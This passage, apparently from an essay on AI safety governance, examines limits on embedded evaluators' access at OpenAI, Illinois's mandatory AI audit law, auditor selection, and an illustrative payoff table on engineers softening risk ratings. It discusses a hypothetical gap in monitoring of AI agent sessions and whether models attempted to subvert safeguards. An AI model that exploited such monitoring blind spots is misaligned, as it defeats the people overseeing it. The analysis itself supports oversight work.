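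Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

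Suppose the monitoring gap were at OpenAI. One of the claims Apollo will examine is that models have not attempted to subvert safeguards during internal use. A list of flagged behaviour would look reassuring because it would leave out the sessions that the monitor missed. But if Apollo can compare the number of sessions monitored with the number the agents ran, it will find the missing 6% whatever the engineers write in their assessment.

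Apollo would have more trouble learning that one engineer thought the gap was serious, because she made her argument in a chat channel that assessors can't read. If she isn't on the approved list and writes to Apollo herself, OpenAI will find out before she and Apollo can have a proper conversation. If she is on the list and repeats her view, Apollo will probably need OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. That requirement protects her from being misquoted, but she has to assume that her employer will hear what she said.

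Some of OpenAI's staff may decide not to risk talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, as writing that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. His account is second-hand, and OpenAI disputes his explanation for the dismissals. But a rule that the company must know about a conversation in advance would not reassure anyone who has that fear.

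An assessor with a narrow subject can miss a problem entirely. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. If the monitoring gap affects agents outside the training run that METR is studying, METR is unlikely to find it. Thezvi also complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams.

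Anthropic has given six people at METR something like an employee's access. An evaluator with that access has a better chance of finding disagreements among engineers in chat channels. But the engineers know this, and may discuss later disagreements in person.

### An audit required by law

All the embedded evaluators are there because a company invited them. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September includes independent evaluation, but the accord is voluntary and, as Reuters notes, does not specify how to carry out the evaluations.

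Illinois will go further from January 2028, when SB 315 will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary, MINT reports. The governor signed the bill on 6 July 2026. The European code already requires its signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Some bills in the US Congress would also require audits of the leading AI companies, according to Goyal and colleagues.

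The Illinois auditors will check compliance, so their findings will depend largely on what the company has promised. If its safety framework commits it to monitoring every agent session, the 6% gap is a breach, and the engineers who wrote "moderate" have supplied the evidence. If the framework commits it only to "appropriate monitoring", the auditor may find that the company complied, and the published summary may never mention the gap. A company that expects audits therefore has a reason to make vague commitments. Its engineers could then be completely frank without putting the company in breach.

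A company can't withdraw from a compulsory audit the way it could from METR's pilot, but it can look for a lenient auditor if the law lets it choose. Miles Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to prevent this, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also propose an oversight body that could revoke auditors' accreditation. Brundage, who runs AVERI, has separately suggested that companies could pay for audits but not select the auditor, according to MINT.

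An annual audit can also miss a gap that opens in February and closes in October, or approve a monitor that fails a week later. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse when a condition no longer held. One condition might be that the monitor still covers at least 99% of sessions. The company would then have to keep measuring that figure, which would make it harder to use a vague phrase like "the large majority" instead.

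Publishing only a summary keeps the details out of newspapers, but a prosecutor or plaintiff might still obtain the full audit. Illinois would need a separate rule to prevent that, and if the audit quotes a privileged document, the company also risks waiving privilege. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for auditing and safety research done in good faith, but warn against leaving a gap in liability. A safe harbour would mainly reassure the auditor, and an engineer whose risk rating of "moderate" appears in the audit would still have reason to worry.

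### How protection and detection work together

A summary protects the engineers but makes softening easy to hide. An evaluator with full access is more likely to catch softening, but also gives people more reason to worry about what they write down. The earlier figures for a single engineer show how these effects combine. A frank rating has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100 if a hostile reader uses it. A softened rating has a benefit of 6 and a harm of 15 if a hostile reader uses it, and the engineer loses 100 if a reviewer catches her softening. Suppose that she also loses 5 inside the company for being frank, because her manager would rather not read "moderate". The probabilities in the table are invented, and the last two columns show her expected gain.

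| Arrangement | Chance of hostile use | Chance that a reviewer catches softening | Frank rating | Softened rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator reads a summary | 2% | 0% | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Reviewer reads the full text | 3% | 3% | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Embedded evaluator reads the records | 4% | 15% | 1.0 | −9.6 |
| Embedded evaluator, with a lawsuit likely | 25% | 15% | −20.0 | −12.8 |

When the regulator reads only a summary, the engineer softens her rating even though almost nobody could use it against her. She would soften it even if the chance of hostile use were zero, because softening would then be worth 6 to her and frankness 5.

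An embedded evaluator leads her to choose frankness, but only while the evaluator's access doesn't expose her to many other readers. If the evaluator has a 15% chance of catching her softening an assessment, she is better off being frank until the chance of hostile use passes about 16%. In the last row, a lawsuit has raised the chance of hostile use to 25%, so she softens again, even though the evaluator is as likely to catch her as before.

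A use restriction could make her frank again while still giving the evaluator access. If a law halved the harm a hostile reader could do with either rating, she would expect to lose 7.5 by being frank and 10.9 by softening. She would still wish she had never found the gap, so a company that wants its engineers to look for gaps would need to protect them further.

A company cannot grant this legal protection, because its promises do not bind prosecutors or plaintiffs. It has more control over how it treats employees who write frank assessments. Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report breaches of its policy, but that doesn't cover an engineer who rates a risk "moderate" in a routine assessment, because she isn't reporting a breach. Companies could extend the promise to the people who write the assessments, and let an embedded evaluator check whether they keep it.
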